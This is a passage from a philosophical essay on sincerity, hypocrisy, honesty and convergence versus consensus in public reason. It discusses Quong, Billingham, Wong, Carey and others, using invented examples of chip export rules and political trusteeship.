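Shared reasons may be a poor source of assurance. A Catholic who defends religious freedom only in terms that anyone could use reveals little about whether her Catholicism supports it. If she explains why her faith requires it, her neighbours learn that she is unlikely to abandon it if Catholics become a majority. Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich, whose 2016 article Tyndal cites, argue that a society may become more stable if citizens can appeal to reasons they do not share. Weithman (2025) makes a related point about Rawls in *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth*. Rawls's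 citizens are supposed to know that their different doctrines support the same political principles, and they can hardly know this without knowing something about those doctrines. If that is right, people who keep quiet about their deeper reasons make it harder for others to trust them, even when their public reasons are good.

### Whether institutions can make sincerity pay

Kogelmann (2019), in *Public Reason's Chaos Theorem*, argues that a government cannot design public debate so that people always do best by arguing sincerely. His proof extends the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. The theorem covers any voting rule that picks a single winner from three or more options, where each option can win and voters may rank the options in any order. Unless such a rule makes one voter a dictator, a voter can sometimes get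 a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

An invented vote on chip exports shows how this happens. Nine legislators choose between the wide licensing rule, the narrow one and no rule. Each votes for one option, the option with the most votes wins, and a tie for first place leaves exports unrestricted. Four legislators vote for no rule and four for the narrow rule. The ninth likes the wide rule best and no rule least. If she votes for the wide rule, the other two options tie at four votes each and she gets no rule, her last choice. If she votes for the narrow rule, it wins five to four. A different voting rule might remove her incentive to misreport, but by the theorem it would create one in some other situation. Her motive need not be selfish, since she may be ranking the options by what she thinks justice requires.

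Kogelmann argues that public reason's incompleteness undermines assurance. Most Rawlsians accept that public reason is often incomplete, meaning that it does not single out one conclusion, but they think this is harmless because citizens may legitimately adopt any conclusion that public reasons adequately support. Kogelmann's objection is that a citizen can then use good public reasons to argue for whichever conclusion suits her private interests, and her listeners cannot tell from the argument whether she cares about justice. He also proves that no arrangement of deliberative institutions can solve this problem by ensuring that citizens always have an incentive to argue only for conclusions they believe justice favours.

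Kogelmann proves that no institution can always keep insincerity from being advantageous. The proof does not show that insincerity is often advantageous, or that people will be insincere whenever it is. The ninth legislator had to know how the other eight would vote, and people in a large public debate rarely know anything so exact. An institution could fail in a few unusual situations and still give citizens decent assurance. The proof also has no bearing on whether sincerity is a duty, since people need duties most when they would benefit from breaking them. It does show that institutions cannot make conscience unnecessary. Neblo hopes only for partial enforcement, which the theorem does not rule out.

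### In defence of hypocrites

Some political theorists think insincerity does more good than harm. The American theorist Judith Shklar wrote that "hypocrisy is one of the few vices to bolster liberal democracy", a line Neblo quotes to argue against it. Shklar thought cruelty the worst political vice and was willing to tolerate hypocrisy as a protection against it. People who despise each other can still share a government if they pretend otherwise in public. She also worried that politicians exposing each other's hypocrisy can avoid discussing whether anyone's policies are any good.

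The legal scholar Guido Calabresi has made a similar case for some judicial subterfuge. He argues that when a society's values conflict, judges who hide the real reason for a decision may let it keep affirming all of those values. Schwartzman discusses this argument in the talk transcribed by the University of Virginia School of Law.

The social theorist Jon Elster argues that having to speak in terms of the common good constrains even insincere speakers, an effect he calls "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Such a speaker cannot justify a law by saying that it benefits him. He has to offer a principle, and if it fits his interests too neatly his listeners will be suspicious, so he may have to propose something that also benefits others. He also cannot easily abandon the principle once he has stated it. A steelmaker who demands a tariff in the name of national defence will find it awkward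 to object when the government cites national defence to restrict his exports.

Neblo doubts that this effect is strong. He cites the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro, who found in 2000 that American politicians tend to choose their policies first and then use polls to find the most effective rationale. If that is typical, the need for a public rationale changes what politicians say much more than what they do. Elster's effect should be strongest when a proposal has no respectable public rationale, or when opponents can hold a speaker to past statements. It is probably weak on a question like chip exports, where several different rules have a plausible security argument.

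Critics of Audi's motive principle object that a good argument is good whoever offers it, and that attacking the speaker instead is arguing ad hominem. The same objection applies to a sincerity requirement. Neblo replies that some ad hominem arguments are good. If an obviously uninformed person makes confident claims about the safety of nuclear reactors, it is fair to tell him that he does not know what he is talking about. Speaking is also a way of acting, as when a groom marries his bride by saying "I do". An accusation of insincerity does not weaken the speaker's argument, but it can show that she acted wrongly in using it.

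Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. A citizen who wants to know whether a chip rule is justified should examine the security argument. The minister's private beliefs matter to that question only where he has to rely on her word. They matter more if he wants to know whether she treated him as an equal, or whether to trust her next time. Defenders of public reason cannot dismiss these questions, since sincerity is part of Rawls's test of legitimacy.

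### Integrity and concern for truth

Other writers agree that public debate is going badly but doubt that the main problem is a lack of sincerity. In *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, Chrisman (2022) contrasts the ideals of expressive sincerity and discursive integrity. Expressive sincerity is a match between what a person says and what she thinks. Discursive integrity is, roughly, treating one's public statements as commitments, which means keeping them consistent and defending them when others challenge them.

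A person can have sincerity without integrity, or integrity without sincerity. A politician who tells farmers one thing on Monday and shopkeepers the opposite on Friday, believing each as he says it, is sincere but has no integrity. A minister who argues a security case for a chip rule while privately doubting it is insincere. But she shows integrity if she accepts whatever the case implies, settles for a narrow rule if it supports nothing wider, and gives it up when someone refutes it. Debate can then correct her mistakes almost as well as if she believed what she said.

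Chrisman accepts that expressive sincerity is valuable and argues only that people should not ignore integrity. Integrity has a large practical advantage because outsiders can check much of it by comparing a person's statements with one another and with her actions. A speaker can give a true but partial reason and still have integrity, provided she accepts what follows from that reason even when she would prefer something else.

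Bistagnino would replace sincerity with what she calls reliability. A reliable speaker has some justification for what she proposes, argues in a predictable way, and does not use reasons or evidence that she knows to be false. Bistagnino also distinguishes cheating, where a speaker's real aim is incompatible with the reason she gives, from mere strategy, where the two are compatible. Brian Carey makes a somewhat similar proposal in *Public Reason-Honesty, Not Sincerity*, where he asks for honesty instead of sincerity.

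A compatibility requirement is easy to meet. Preventing extinction and defending the country are compatible aims, so an official could meet it even if she wanted the wide rule and knew that security concerns justified only the narrow one. She would have to avoid false statements but could leave out any true ones she liked.

Markovits, in *The Politics of Sincerity*, regards the search for sincere politicians as a dangerous distraction from whether what they say is true. Weithman's 2025 article helps explain why sincere speakers can say false things. He distinguishes contempt for truth, which a speaker shows by acting as if truth doesn't matter, from indifference to it, which can extend to the methods people use to find things out. His example is the Fox News commentator Laura Ingraham, who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a cure for COVID and dismissed the lack of clinical trials by saying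 that scientists want a controlled study on "whether the sky is blue". Ingraham may well have believed that the drug worked. A speaker can be sincere in Schwartzman's basic sense about something she has never checked, which is a good reason to prefer Quong's condition that her beliefs be reasonable.

Cohen and David Estlund both take Rawls to exclude claims of truth from public reason, because he wrote that his political conception "does without the concept of truth". This would make any sincerity requirement awkward, since to believe a reason is to take it to be true. It would also mean that nobody could justify a tax by saying it is true that the tax would reduce inequality.

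Weithman argues that they have misread Rawls, who was describing how he presents his own theory. Rawls offers it as reasonable so that people who disagree about whether moral principles can be true can all accept it. He did not ask citizens to argue in the same way, and he wanted arguments about basic justice to rest, as far as possible, on "plain truths now widely accepted". On Weithman's reading, the truth of an empirical claim can be a public reason, but Rawls denies that a claim from a comprehensive doctrine becomes a good public reason merely because the speaker thinks it is true.

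An official who defends a chip rule on security grounds should therefore care whether her claims about missiles are accurate as well as whether she believes them. If she has checked them and reports them fairly, she shows concern for truth even if she never mentions extinction. She shows less concern for truth if she also assures people that security is the government's only reason.

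## Whether one may offer reasons one does not share

Sometimes the argument most likely to persuade an audience is one that the speaker does not accept. A minister with no religion may want to point out that her bill fits the faith of half the chamber. That faith can help to justify the bill on the convergence view, but not on the consensus view. Quong thinks that people cannot sincerely support a law that rests on convergence alone. If he is right, anyone who accepts his sincerity requirement must also accept the consensus view.

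### Quong's argument against convergence

Billingham retells the argument with two citizens, Alf and Betty, who support the same law for different reasons. Suppose the law forbids felling an old forest. Alf, a Christian, supports it because he believes that God put forests in human care. Betty, a pantheist, supports it because she believes that the forest is itself divine. Each thinks the other's belief is false, and neither has any other reason for the law. (The forest is an invented example.) Quong's argument then goes like this:

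1. Alf may support the law only if he reasonably believes that Betty is justified in endorsing it.
2. Betty's only reason for endorsing it is that the forest is divine.
3. Alf believes that the forest is not divine.
4. Nobody is justified in endorsing a law because of a false belief.
5. So Alf must believe that Betty is not justified in endorsing the law.
6. So Alf cannot sincerely support it.
7. Betty thinks Alf's reason is false too, so she cannot sincerely support it either.

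Everyone in this tiny society wants the law, yet nobody in it can sincerely support it.

The first step comes from Quong's principle of justificatory sincerity. If Alf told Betty that the forest's divinity was a reason for her to support the law, he would also break Quong's rule about which arguments he may offer. But the first step applies to his support for the law even if he never argues for it.

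Wong explains in *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* that Quong accepts a weak form of consensus, in which people may support a law for different public reasons, provided those reasons are accessible to everyone by common standards. If Alf wanted to keep the forest because it prevents floods, and Betty because it gives the town somewhere to walk, each could see that the other had a good reason. Quong objects only when each thinks the other has no good reason.

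The fourth step is the controversial one. Quong holds that careful reasoning from false premises does not make a person justified. Audi has a similar worry, which Zoffoli quotes in his chapter of Baiasu and Loriaux's book: "Why should others be moved if I am not?"

### Being justified by one's own lights

Convergence theorists reply that a false belief can still give someone a reason. In Billingham's example, Charles accepts the authority of the Torah and therefore thinks it would be wrong for him to eat pork. Deborah does not accept the Torah and sees nothing wrong with his eating pork, but she can agree that his faith gives Charles a reason not to eat it, and that it is rational for him to act on that reason.

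Aristotle was wrong that the sun went round the earth, but he was justified in believing it on the evidence he had. Billingham uses this case to distinguish an argument's soundness from a person's rationality in accepting it, which Quong seems to conflate. Following the philosopher Christopher Eberle, he says that soundness depends on whether the argument really supports its conclusion, while rationality depends on whether the argument appears sound to the person, given her evidence, after she has examined it properly. Quong seems to allow, in a footnote that Billingham cites, that someone who reasons blamelessly from limited evidence can be justified in believing something false. The fourth step is therefore too strong. Quong has to say that public justification needs more than this kind of justification, and that Alf must think Betty justified "full stop", as Billingham puts it.

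Convergence theorists call the weaker standard open justification. A belief is openly justified for a person if it follows from what she already believes and values, once she has adequate information, reasons competently and has reasonably coherent beliefs. Because she may have missed an obvious fact or made a blunder, the theorists ask what she would accept after correcting such mistakes, a procedure they call moderate idealisation. Suppose Betty supports a law protecting part of a forest because she thinks the forest is divine, but only on its north side. She has not noticed that the law protects only the south side. She would withdraw her support if she checked the map, so the law is not openly justified to her.

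Moderate idealisation would correct a mistake such as Betty's misreading of a map, but it would not make her a Christian. Some philosophers go much further and ask what a fully rational and fully informed person would accept. On that approach, Alf can justify a law to Betty with the reasons he thinks are true, as long as he believes that an idealised Betty would agree with him. Billingham objects that this offers a justification to somebody who doesn't exist and gives the actual Betty, whom the law will bind, no reason she can recognise.

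Billingham thinks Quong makes the opposite mistake by counting only reasons that both Alf and Betty accept. He regards this as disrespectful too, because it ignores that Betty can rationally reach a conclusion from beliefs Alf rejects. In *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, Vallier (2010) also holds that the convergence view shows more respect for pluralism and individual liberty, and he argues that consensus discriminates against many religious communities by refusing to count their reasons.

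Wong quotes an example Gaus gives from his own profession. Gaus thinks that virtue theory is a mistaken account of social morality, but that colleagues who accept it have considerable warrant for their beliefs. While discussing property rules with one of them, he points out that by her own theory one rule is better than another. He sees no insincerity or manipulation in this, and it is hard to disagree. But the example is persuasive partly because his colleague presumably knows that he is not a virtue theorist. If he had let her think he was one, she would have had some cause for complaint.

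Billingham also relaxes Quong's condition about the listener. Nobody can know that every one of millions of citizens is justified in endorsing a law, so Billingham requires only that Alf not believe that the law cannot be justified to Betty. This is more realistic, but it may be too weak, because an official could easily meet it by deliberately not finding out what her opponents think. Quong's word "reasonably" would rule this out, and it would probably be wise to keep some version of it.

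With these changes, a law can have sincere supporters who share no reason for it. Billingham imagines a society deciding whether to provide an income for the long-term unemployed. A follower of the libertarian Robert Nozick supports it because without it the unemployed would be worse off than if nobody had ever claimed any property. A follower of Rawls supports it because it helps the people who have least, and a Christian supports it because of the Bible's command to help the poor. Each thinks the law is right and can see why the others, with their beliefs, think so. Billingham thinks they can admit all this to one another and support the law together without being insincere.

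### Intelligible reasons and known falsehoods

Billingham thinks that even if Betty's reasons depend on her own beliefs, Alf should not just take her word that she has one. He agrees with Gaus and Vallier that a reason can help to justify a law only if it is intelligible to other people, meaning that they can see why it is a reason for the person who holds it. Alf can find pantheism absurd and still understand why a pantheist would protect a forest. But if Betty said that the forest is divine and the speed limit should therefore be lower, Alf might not see why this was a reason for her. In that case, he could not sincerely claim that the lower limit was justified to her. If he accepted her word anyway, he would be helping to coerce her on grounds he did not understand.

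Reasons that depend on private religious experience are harder to judge. A reviewer asked Billingham about a citizen who believes she directly perceives what God commands. He tentatively replies that her belief can be intelligible to people who think it misguided, provided it belongs to a broader and fairly coherent worldview.

He is much firmer about beliefs that rest on false information. He argues that it would be disrespectful to justify coercion to a present-day Aristotle by appealing to his belief that the sun orbits the earth, because easily available evidence disproves that belief and nobody can now be openly justified in holding it. Similarly, if Betty thinks a law is justified because of information that Alf knows is false, Alf manipulates her by presenting the law as justified to her.

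This limit rules out much of ordinary politics. Suppose a newspaper reports that a rival army has built a missile around a certain chip, and many voters support export controls because of the report. A minister who knows the report is wrong cannot rely on their support as evidence that the controls are justified to them, even if the voters are sincere and she never repeated the claim.

Billingham's account can give conflicting answers when the evidence is secret. If the minister knows the report is wrong only because she has seen classified intelligence, the voters could not easily have found out. They may therefore be justified in supporting the controls under the test of open justification, just as Aristotle was justified about the sun. But the minister still wrongs them under Billingham's own description of manipulation, because she relies on something she knows is false. The second answer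 seems better, because he wants a sincerity requirement to prevent manipulation, and a manipulator with secret knowledge is more dangerous than one anybody could check.

Alf thinks pantheism and the newspaper report are both false, but Billingham treats pantheism more leniently, presumably because no easily available evidence disproves it. Many political claims fall between the two. A forecast that a rival will depend on imported chips in ten years may be doubtful, but nobody knows that it is false. If the minister merely thinks it unlikely, and a well-informed person could believe it, she may treat it as a reason for people who do, but she may not assert it as her own view.

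Tyndal finds intelligibility too weak a requirement. If each person sets his own standards of evidence, others can criticise the conclusions a man draws from his belief that a colony of unicorns lives on top of Mount Everest, but not the belief itself. Tyndal therefore requires reasons to satisfy some shared standards of evidence and inference. He would still let a citizen rely on an unshared doctrine that meets those standards, so he too departs from the consensus view.

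Billingham could answer that moderate idealisation removes the man's belief in unicorns, because he could easily learn that there are none. But this answer assumes that satellite photographs and climbers' reports count as evidence for him whether or not he thinks so. Billingham seems to need at least a few shared standards to maintain his limit on known falsehoods, which puts him closer to Tyndal than their different terminology suggests.

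### Whether citizens must think one another rational

Quong replies that to regard Betty as justified in a belief he rejects, Alf has to accept a "moderate form of relativism about reason", the view that conflicting systems of belief can each be justified for the people who hold them. Many reasonable citizens do not accept that. Zoffoli gives the example of an atheist socialist who regards religion as an irrational illusion, and adds that many Catholics see rival doctrines as mere errors. Such people can still be reasonable in Rawls's sense, which does not require any particular theory of knowledge.

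Wong also defends the consensus view, at least for officials, but thinks this reply fails because it confuses two levels. A philosopher explaining how laws can be justified has to take into account that free societies contain many conflicting outlooks, but individual citizens do not have to be relativists. In Wong's example, a Catholic named Ada supports a welfare policy because of a verse in Matthew's Gospel, while an atheist named Ben supports it because he follows Rawls. Each can believe that there is one truth and that the other has missed it, and still understand how the other's doctrine leads to the policy.

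Zoffoli thinks Gaus's similar distinction between a philosopher's perspective and that of ordinary moral agents does not help, because sincerity depends on what people actually believe. If a philosopher concludes that Betty is justified, but Alf thinks she is irrational, Alf is still insincere when he claims that the law is justified to her.

Zoffoli is right about that Alf, but Wong's Ben is different. Ben thinks Ada's religion is false, but he does not think she is irrational, and he can see that the policy follows from her religion. Whether this is enough for sincerity depends on whether being justified relative to one's own doctrine counts as being justified, which was the original disagreement between Quong and Billingham. Quong's reply therefore shows that a citizen's sincerity may depend on her opinion of her neighbours, but not that convergence is always insincere. She can sincerely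 accept that they have reasons of their own if she thinks they are mistaken, but not if she thinks they are irrational.

### Whether the consensus view does any better

Zoffoli accepts that Quong's principle counts against convergence but argues that it also undermines the consensus view. Consensus theorists want reasons that all citizens could share. These cannot be only the reasons that all citizens do share, because people reject good reasons out of stubbornness or confusion. A theorist needs a standard of good reasoning to say which reasons people could share, and reasonable citizens disagree about such standards. If Quong may not rely on Gaus's theory of justified belief because some reasonable citizens reject it, it is hard to see how he can rely on any other.

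Quong could try to rely on common sense. Zoffoli answers that common-sense reasoning is full of well-documented fallacies and isn't sound just because it is popular. If Quong said that a standard is good because citizens accept it, he would have to show that they have good reasons for accepting it, which would require another standard, and so on without end. Quong also holds that a person can have a "reasonable belief" without being justified in it. Zoffoli thinks this makes matters worse, since a theory of public justification should not let unjustified beliefs justify laws. He concludes that sincerity is desirable in public debate but should not be a strict requirement.

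Quong's position still has one advantage. On the consensus view, Alf offers Betty a reason that he himself thinks is good, so he can believe that she would be justified in accepting it without having a theory of how people can be justified in false beliefs. He has to assess reasons he rejects only on the convergence view. Zoffoli shows that a consensus theorist needs a theory of good reasoning, but does not show that every sincere citizen needs one.

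But this advantage disappears when citizens weigh shared values differently. Billingham imagines a law that reduces inequality but restricts freedom of choice. Anthony and Belinda care about both equality and freedom, but Anthony thinks the gain in equality outweighs the loss of freedom, and Belinda thinks the law restricts freedom too much. Quong holds that the law can still be justified to Belinda, because she and Anthony share a standard and disagree only about how to apply it. Billingham replies that it is not justified to her, because she has decisive reason to reject it. On Quong's account, Anthony can tell Belinda that the law is justified to her while knowing that, on her own balance of reasons, it is not, which is at least as awkward as anything Alf has to say to Betty about the forest.

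Billingham requires a law to be acceptable to each citizen when she counts all her reasons, including religious ones. She need only think it better than no law on the subject, not the best possible law. The convergence view thus lets more kinds of reasons count but is stricter about whether a citizen has enough of them. A citizen who would prefer no chip rule to the proposed one, even after correcting obvious mistakes, can defeat it. In a later paper, *Convergence Liberalism and the Problem of Disagreement Concerning Public Justification*, Billingham describes a difficulty this creates. If the state may impose only laws that everyone believes are publicly justified, it will have few laws or none. If it may impose others, some citizens will have to obey laws they do not believe are justified to everyone, which seems to contradict the point of the convergence view.

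Tyndal answers Quong's argument differently. He accepts that public reason may need some sincerity requirement, but only to prevent manipulation. He denies that this gives anyone a reason to exclude unshared reasons, since a speaker can manipulate people with a misleading crime statistic as easily as with a misused psalm. He also points out an odd result of the consensus view. If every citizen agrees to a law, but one of them, Sky, agrees only for religious reasons, a consensus theorist has to tell Sky that she agreed for the wrong reason. The theorist, who aims to justify laws to everyone, then undermines the justification of a law that everyone accepts.

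Rawls's proviso, which lets people supply their public reasons later, is a further problem for Quong. Tyndal, drawing on Audi, asks how someone who has no public reasons today can sincerely claim that she will have them later. If Quong is right about sincerity, the proviso seems to permit some of the disrespect he wants to rule out.

Wong suggests that Quong's argument is about which kinds of reason people may rely on, rather than about sincerity, which concerns whether they believe what they say. This seems right. Alf says he supports the forest law because of his faith, and he does, so if something is wrong with the law, it is not that he has misled anyone. Wong instead rejects convergence on the ground that officials hold power in trust for all citizens and must answer to them in terms they can assess.

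### Reasoning from conjecture

Alf could also argue from Betty's own reason. This would be reasoning from conjecture, which Rawls describes as a way to show people that their own doctrines allow them to accept a reasonable political conception. For example, a secular legislator might tell a devout colleague that, according to the colleague's own scripture, faith is worthless unless people come to it freely, so the colleague has a religious reason to support religious toleration.

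Rawls requires a speaker who uses conjecture to be sincere and not manipulative. She must explain openly what she is doing and say that she does not assert the premises she is arguing from. Her aim should be to clear up a misunderstanding, which may turn out to be hers as well as her listener's. Rawls also does not treat conjecture as a substitute for public reasons. In the example, conjecture gives the devout colleague a way to accept toleration, but the public case for toleration still has to succeed without his scripture.

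Schwartzman develops the idea in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012). He starts from an objection to Rawls, that political liberalism has no way to settle conflicts between public and non-public reasons. Someone who thinks that God's law overrides the constitution will not be persuaded by another argument from the constitution. Schwartzman proposes that political liberals reason from within the doctrines of at least some of these citizens, whom Rawls would call unreasonable. He answers objections about insincerity, cultural imperialism and epistemic authority. For example, a non-Muslim legislator who lectures Muslims about the real meaning of Islam may seem to be arguing in bad faith or condescending to them, and she may know very little about Islam.

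The political theorist Bryan Garsten, whom Zoffoli quotes, says conjecture sounds a lot like rhetoric, since the speaker starts from her audience's opinions and uses them to persuade. Zoffoli replies on behalf of the convergence theorists that arguing from premises one thinks crazy is different from arguing from premises one thinks wrong but not unreasonable. In the second case, the speaker may believe that her listener is justified in holding his premises and that her conclusion follows from them.

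Even in an openly conjectural argument, the speaker has to believe that her conclusion follows. If she knows that it does not, she is doing what Tyndal's Ari did when he kept pressing an argument on Sky that he knew was bad. She also has to take some care in attributing beliefs to her listener. If a legislator knows only one verse of scripture, and found it that morning, she should probably ask a question about it instead of arguing from it.

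Admitting that one does not share a reason matters most when listeners treat the speaker as a source of information. Suppose an official who thinks war with a rival is unlikely tells a committee of hawks that export controls would help win it. If she says she does not share their forecast, they can consider whether it justifies the controls. If she says nothing, they will probably assume she shares it, and some will become more confident in it because an expert seems to agree. Her argument for the controls is the same either way, but her silence gives them false evidence about the risk of war.

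### Carey's honesty principle

Carey would extend this permission to almost any reason, provided the speaker is open about what she thinks of it. Under his honesty principle, which Wong quotes, anyone who offers a reason for a political proposal should declare publicly whether she believes it is a public reason sufficient to justify the proposal. She may offer a religious reason, or one she thinks too weak, if she says that she does not believe it meets this standard. Schwartzman's principle for judges, by contrast, would forbid her to present the weak reason as her ground.

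Carey argues that Ada need not disrespect Ben by offering him an argument that she thinks no reasonable person would accept. The burdens of judgment affect her as well as Ben, so she may be wrong about the argument, and offering it is a way to find out. As long as she doesn't lie about her beliefs or intentions, she is not treating Ben as unreasonable.

Carey makes a similar argument about manipulation, by which he means withholding information or presenting it misleadingly to bring someone to the conclusion one wants. If Ada has to tell Ben what she thinks of her own argument, he will be on his guard. Carey claims only that honesty makes manipulation much less effective, not that it makes it impossible. Tyndal also cites him for the point that admitting non-public reasons may bring more people into public debate and produce more stable agreements.

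Carey's example is a philosophy professor who is a committed utilitarian. She presents the best arguments for several rival theories, and some of her students give up utilitarianism as a result. She has encouraged them to believe something she thinks is false, but few would say she has wronged them. She might be wrong about utilitarianism, and in any case her students expect her to give each theory a fair hearing.

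Wong answers that Ada still manipulates Ben if she admits that she does not believe the reason she offers him. She offers it because it looks good from his point of view, so she is encouraging him to believe something she thinks false in order to get the result she wants. The professor is different because she is not trying to get a result, and nobody's life depends on the outcome of a seminar. Wong then imagines that the professor becomes an official and encourages her colleagues to hold false beliefs so that they will vote for a law she thinks will increase total happiness. In that case she has manipulated them, even if they are pleased with the law.

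Wong also thinks Ada could test her doubtful arguments in the background culture, for instance at a university or a club. When she tests an argument in the legislature, others may suspect that she is using them, even if she isn't. Officials are usually better informed and more practised at persuasion than the people they address. A wider choice of permissible reasons would give officials more ways to steer their listeners, and Wong doubts that an honesty rule would protect those listeners enough.

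Wong's main reply is convincing when Ada tries to give Ben a new false belief. It is less convincing when Ben already holds the belief and Ada, having said that she disagrees, points out what follows from it. Rawls calls this conjecture, and it teaches Ben something true about his own position. The official in Wong's example does not tell her colleagues that she thinks the beliefs are false. If she had, they might have ignored her, or at least asked why she wanted them to accept those beliefs. Wong offers no evidence about how well such warnings protect people.

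Billingham's limit on known falsehoods is useful here too. Suppose the minister says she doesn't believe the newspaper's missile story, but that anyone who does should support her rule. She has met Carey's requirement. If she knows the story is false, though, she should correct it instead of inviting people to reason from it. A listener may take "I don't believe it" as a difference of opinion, when she could have told him the story was false.

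### Whether either view permits concealment

The convergence view allows an official and her listeners to support a law for different reasons, but it does not follow that she may conceal her main reason. Billingham's three supporters of the unemployment income could state their reasons openly and lose nothing by it.

The convergence view removes one common excuse for withholding a reason. Convergence theorists cannot tell the official to leave out a religious reason, as consensus theorists can, because that reason may help to justify the law. Gaus describes a division of epistemic labour in which different citizens supply reasons that convince different audiences. If the official keeps her reason to herself, people who would have found it sufficient may never hear it.

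Vallier wants convergence theorists to rely less on deliberation and more on the design of institutions. Individual speakers would still need to explain themselves, because institutions can't produce laws that suit citizens' diverse reasons without some way to find out what those reasons are. Officials who hide their own reasons make that harder.

Concealment can also defeat the justification itself. Suppose a trader supports the wide licensing rule because he wants to keep chips away from foreign armies. The official supports it because it would slow AI development everywhere, and she plans to refuse licences to civilian buyers for that purpose. If the trader knew her plan, he would prefer no rule. The rule may then be justified to him only while he lacks information that she could give him. Because she knows this, she cannot sincerely claim that he has sufficient reason to accept the rule.

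If her hidden aim did not affect how she would apply the rule, and the trader would support it anyway, a convergence theorist would have no such objection, but he could not give her permission either. She might still mislead people about the basis of her decision, which is a separate wrong.

Carey's principle also protects an official less than she might like. Read literally, it applies to the reasons she offers, so if she believes that security is a sufficient public reason and says so, she can satisfy it without mentioning extinction. If she thinks the security reason is insufficient, she has to admit that in public, and someone will ask what her other reasons are. Carey's account of manipulation is broader than the literal rule. It includes withholding information to steer people towards a conclusion, and Wong understands him to forbid speakers to hide their real reasons in order to deceive.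 The official might leave out a reason because her speech was short or because nobody asked. But if she left it out so that her listeners would not weigh it, she would be manipulating them in Carey's sense, even if she was honest about every reason she gave.

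## Whether officials owe more sincerity than citizens

Carey's honesty principle applies to both ministers and private citizens. Many theorists think ministers owe more, because a minister can make rules that the state will enforce with fines and prison, while one voter has almost no effect. For this reason, Wong discusses only officials in *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty*, including members of parliament, ministers, judges and civil servants. He leaves open what ordinary citizens owe.

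### Exempting citizens

Habermas, in *Religion in the Public Sphere*, places the duty to justify policies in generally accessible terms only on people who hold public office or are running for it. His argument concerns religious citizens. He says that a devout person's faith is a source of energy for her whole life, and that her religion may require her to base her views about justice on it. A state that protects this way of life cannot also expect her to give a separate secular argument whenever she speaks about politics. Habermas adds that many believers lack the knowledge or imagination to find such an argument, and that people can't have a duty to do something they are unable to do.

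He therefore describes an "institutional threshold" between citizens' informal debates, where religious language is allowed, and the work of parliaments, courts and ministries, where only secular reasons count. Habermas would even let the president of a parliament strike religious statements from the minutes. A religious argument can cross the threshold only after someone translates it into language that everyone can follow, and Habermas expects secular citizens to help translate it. He thinks that without the threshold, a religious majority could impose its will on a minority without giving reasons the minority can evaluate.

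According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the political theorist Cécile Laborde similarly holds that only state officials need to justify their actions by accessible reasons, which other people can understand and discuss even if they disagree. Her *On the Parity between Secular and Religious Reasons* (2021) illustrates accessible reasons with Rawls's defence of the British bombing of German cities early in the Second World War. Rawls argued that a society facing imminent annihilation could be justified in attacking civilians. Many people reject his argument, so it is not a shared reason, but it is accessible because they can debate it on secular grounds.

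The small influence of a single citizen is a weak reason to exempt citizens from the sincerity requirement. One legislator in a majority of eighty also makes almost no difference, and nobody would exempt him. Millions of citizens voting together make a large difference, which is why Neblo compares insincere voters to herders who overgraze a common pasture. Some people who hold no office, such as a newspaper owner or the head of an AI company who lobbies for a chip rule, also have great influence.

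Habermas's argument from faith has a similar weakness, since a devout government minister will find it as hard to set her religion aside as a devout voter does. But the minister chose a job in which she acts for other people, and she can resign if her conscience won't let her do it. This seems to me a better reason for treating officials differently, because it does not depend on how much any one person can achieve.

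Neither exemption is mainly about sincerity. Under Habermas's rule, a minister could offer a secular translation that she privately thought feeble, and the president of parliament would have no grounds to strike it from the minutes. Laborde grants that people in the fog of war may use force because of subjective experiences that others cannot assess, but says that her subject is the reasons state officials offer. A citizen exempt from giving accessible reasons still has an ordinary duty not to lie. If she tells her neighbours that a foreign army has put a certain chip in a missile, knowing that it has not, she wrongs them whether or not she holds office.

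### The trustee argument

Wong bases officials' special duty on the claim that they use something that belongs to other people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens jointly own the state's political power.
2. The power an official uses therefore belongs neither to her nor to the people who voted for her. She holds it in trust for all citizens.
3. A trustee must use the owners' property for their common interest, putting her own interests and those of her sect aside.
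4. A trustee must also answer to the owners for her decisions.
5. The owners can assess her decisions only if she gives grounds that they can judge by common standards.
6. So an official must decide on accessible grounds and be ready to state them.

Wong illustrates this with a grocery store that Ada and Ben own together. They take turns buying stock, and one day Ada buys several large boxes of ice cream. When Ben asks why, she says she loves chocolate ice cream. Ben may accept the purchase because he likes another flavour of the same brand, but Wong thinks Ada has still disrespected him by spending the store's money as if she were its only owner. If she had said that local customers like ice cream and the store would make a profit, Ben could have disputed her forecast, and he would have known that she was thinking about the store.

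The example shows why Wong thinks it is not enough for citizens to understand an official's reasons. Ben understands why someone who loves ice cream would buy it. That may be enough for a respectful conversation about food, but it is not enough to justify spending money that is half his.

A convergence theorist might reply that each citizen privately owns an equal share of political power. An official would then be a trustee only for the people who elected her, and could rely on a religion they shared. Wong answers that citizens want to see themselves as joint authors of their institutions, an interest he takes from the philosopher Anna Stilz. He adds that they will feel less alienated if they think of political power as common property. He gives no evidence about how people feel, and a citizen who loses a vote may feel alienated on either view. A simpler answer is that the minister's rule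 will also bind people who voted against her, so she owes them an account of it too.

Vallier suggests that religious reasons are less objectionable when someone uses them only to block a law, because blocking a law does not impose a new one. Wong disagrees. In his example, Ben is gay and lives in a state that prohibits same-sex marriage, and Ada's religious reasons lead her to vote against changing the law. Her vote helps keep Ben under a restriction he could reasonably reject. By the same argument, an official who blocks a chip rule would owe citizens an account of her reasons, just as one who proposes it would.

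### Whether trustees must account for their motives

Wong cares mainly about which kinds of reason officials use, which might suggest that a trustee needs only a reason of the right kind. But he also claims that an accessibility requirement would make officials offer reasons "that they truly believe to be justified". That doesn't follow, because Ada could tell Ben that the ice cream will make a profit, which is an accessible reason, while believing that it will lose money.

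The duty to answer to the owners adds the missing requirement that Ada believe her own forecast. If she doesn't, Ben learns nothing about her decision by examining the forecast, and she has not really answered him.

The duty to act in the owners' interest goes further. Suppose Ada believes the ice cream will make a profit, and says so, but knows that frozen peas would make a larger one. She buys the ice cream because she loves it. Everything she tells Ben is true, and he can assess it, but she has still put her own taste before the store's interest. If the trustee argument concerned only her stated grounds, it would permit a version of the conduct Wong's example is meant to condemn.

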